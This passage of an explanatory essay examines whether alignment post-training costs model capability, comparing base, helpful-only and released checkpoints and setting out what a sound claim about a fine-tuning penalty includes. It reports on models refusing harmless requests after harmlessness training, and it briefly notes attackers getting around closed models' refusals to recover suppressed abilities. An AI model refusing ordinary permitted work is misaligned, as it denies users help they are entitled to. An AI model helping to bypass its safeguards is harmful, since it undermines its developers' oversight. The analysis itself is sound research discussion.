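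Researchers can also study an open model with a published base checkpoint. If tuning causes a penalty in that model, a similar penalty in a closed model becomes more plausible. But the size of the penalty could be very different, as it was in the factual-recall results for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, two models from the same developer.

Even access to a base checkpoint might not give outsiders a model without alignment training. OpenAI says its alignment work on Astra began with the choice of pretraining data. A base model can also be hard to use. The *GPT-4 System Card* explains that OpenAI didn't use the base model for comparison because expert testers had trouble getting it to show the behavior they were looking for. A helpful-only version may then be a better guide to hidden abilities, but the base version is still the one to use for measuring what post-training changed.

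### Whether alignment costs capability

People who think alignment makes models less capable can cite real losses, such as InstructGPT's on DROP, Gemma 3's on factual recall and Llama-3.1's on epidemic forecasts. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues instead that some alignment methods make models more capable. Its main example is RLHF, which the leading developers adopted because it made their models more useful. It also cites the gains that Bai and colleagues found in large models.

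Both sides can be right about their own results. After the same post-training, InstructGPT lost 14 points on DROP and gained 14 on RTE. An average of the two would show almost no change, and a benchmark with more tests like DROP, or more like RTE, would seem to support one side. The post says that GPT-4 is far more useful than its base version, while OpenAI's exams show almost no difference. These findings are compatible because a useful assistant has to understand and respond to ordinary requests, which a multiple-choice exam with solved examples hardly tests.

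The popularity of RLHF is good evidence that it makes a better product, but weaker evidence that it improves underlying ability, since customers will pay for a model that is easier to use even if it is no more capable.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to compare an aligned model with. In the comments on the post, one reader argues for comparing it with a model trained on the same feedback to be helpful, but not trained to be harmless. Suppose that on a set of ordinary and sensitive requests, the base model completes 60%, a helpful-only model 80% and the released model 77%. Tuning as a whole raised the completion rate by 17 points, but the harmlessness training lowered it by 3. The post's writers reply that RLHF changes much more than refusals. That is true, and it supports crediting tuning as a whole with the 17-point gain, but it doesn't remove the 3-point loss from harmlessness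 training.

The size of that penalty can depend on how the developer trains the model. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that models refused fewer harmless requests when their safety training started earlier in pretraining. The researchers were right to measure these refusals separately from knowledge and mathematics, because a model that refuses too often may need different safety data, which won't teach it missing facts.

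Another commenter points out that "alignment tax" can also mean the extra difficulty of building a safe advanced AI compared with a dangerous one. Benchmark scores can't measure that difficulty, because RLHF could improve every score in current models and a safe advanced system could still be much harder to build. The post also reports a survey of more than 100 alignment researchers, about 65% of whom rejected the view that progress on alignment and progress on capabilities are mutually exclusive. Rejecting that view is a weaker claim than the post's own, since a developer can make progress on both even if work on one somewhat hinders the other.

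### Why the cause matters if users meet only the tuned model

A practical objection to all these controls is that users never interact with the base model. If an assistant gets only 45% of long arithmetic problems right, an accountant shouldn't rely on it, whatever the reason. The released model's score is enough for that decision, provided that the test resembles the accountant's work.

The cause of a low score matters to anyone who wants to raise it or predict the next model's score. Suppose two assistants both score 45%, but the first one's base model scored 45% and the second one's scored 60%. Repairing the post-training could recover up to 15 points for the second assistant. The first has no measured loss to recover, so its developer would have to teach it something new.

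| Main cause of the low score | Likely remedy | If the next model has a stronger base and the same post-training |
|---|---|---|
| The test's prompt or grader | Change the prompt or grader | The problem will probably recur under the same test |
| The base model also finds the task hard | Better pretraining, task training or tools | The score should rise |
| A post-training step | Change its data or strength, or average the weights | Much of the loss may return |

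These forecasts are rough, because the same post-training can affect base models differently. They are still better than a forecast based on the 45% alone, which would be the same for all three causes.

The objection also assumes that everyone uses the model in its released form. People can fine-tune an open-weight model further, and attackers try to get around closed models' refusals. Both groups may be able to recover an ability that post-training has only suppressed, which would take less work than creating one the base model never had.

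### What a sound claim includes

A claim about a fine-tuning penalty should include the checkpoints, the training step, the interface, the regime, the metric and the uncertainty. "RLHF makes forecasts worse" leaves out nearly all of these. Here they are for the Llama-3.1 result at 70 billion parameters.

| Detail | Llama-3.1 forecasting result |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Llama-3.1-70B, base and instruct, at the same numerical precision |
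| Training step | All of Meta's post-training combined |
| Interface | A prompt of 60 bare numbers, with ten sampled continuations |
| Regime | Simulated epidemics whose growth breaks, forecast 210 steps ahead, with steadily growing linear series as the control |
| Metric | Share of series on which the CRPS was at least ten times worse after tuning |
| Uncertainty | 41 of 100 epidemics (95% interval 31% to 51%) and none of 100 linear series (0% to 4%), from one pair of checkpoints |

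Changing any of these details could change the result, just as switching from CRPS to the Brier score reversed the ranking of the released models. The intervals reflect only the choice of simulated series, not variation between training runs, so even this careful version of the claim applies only to the model Meta released.
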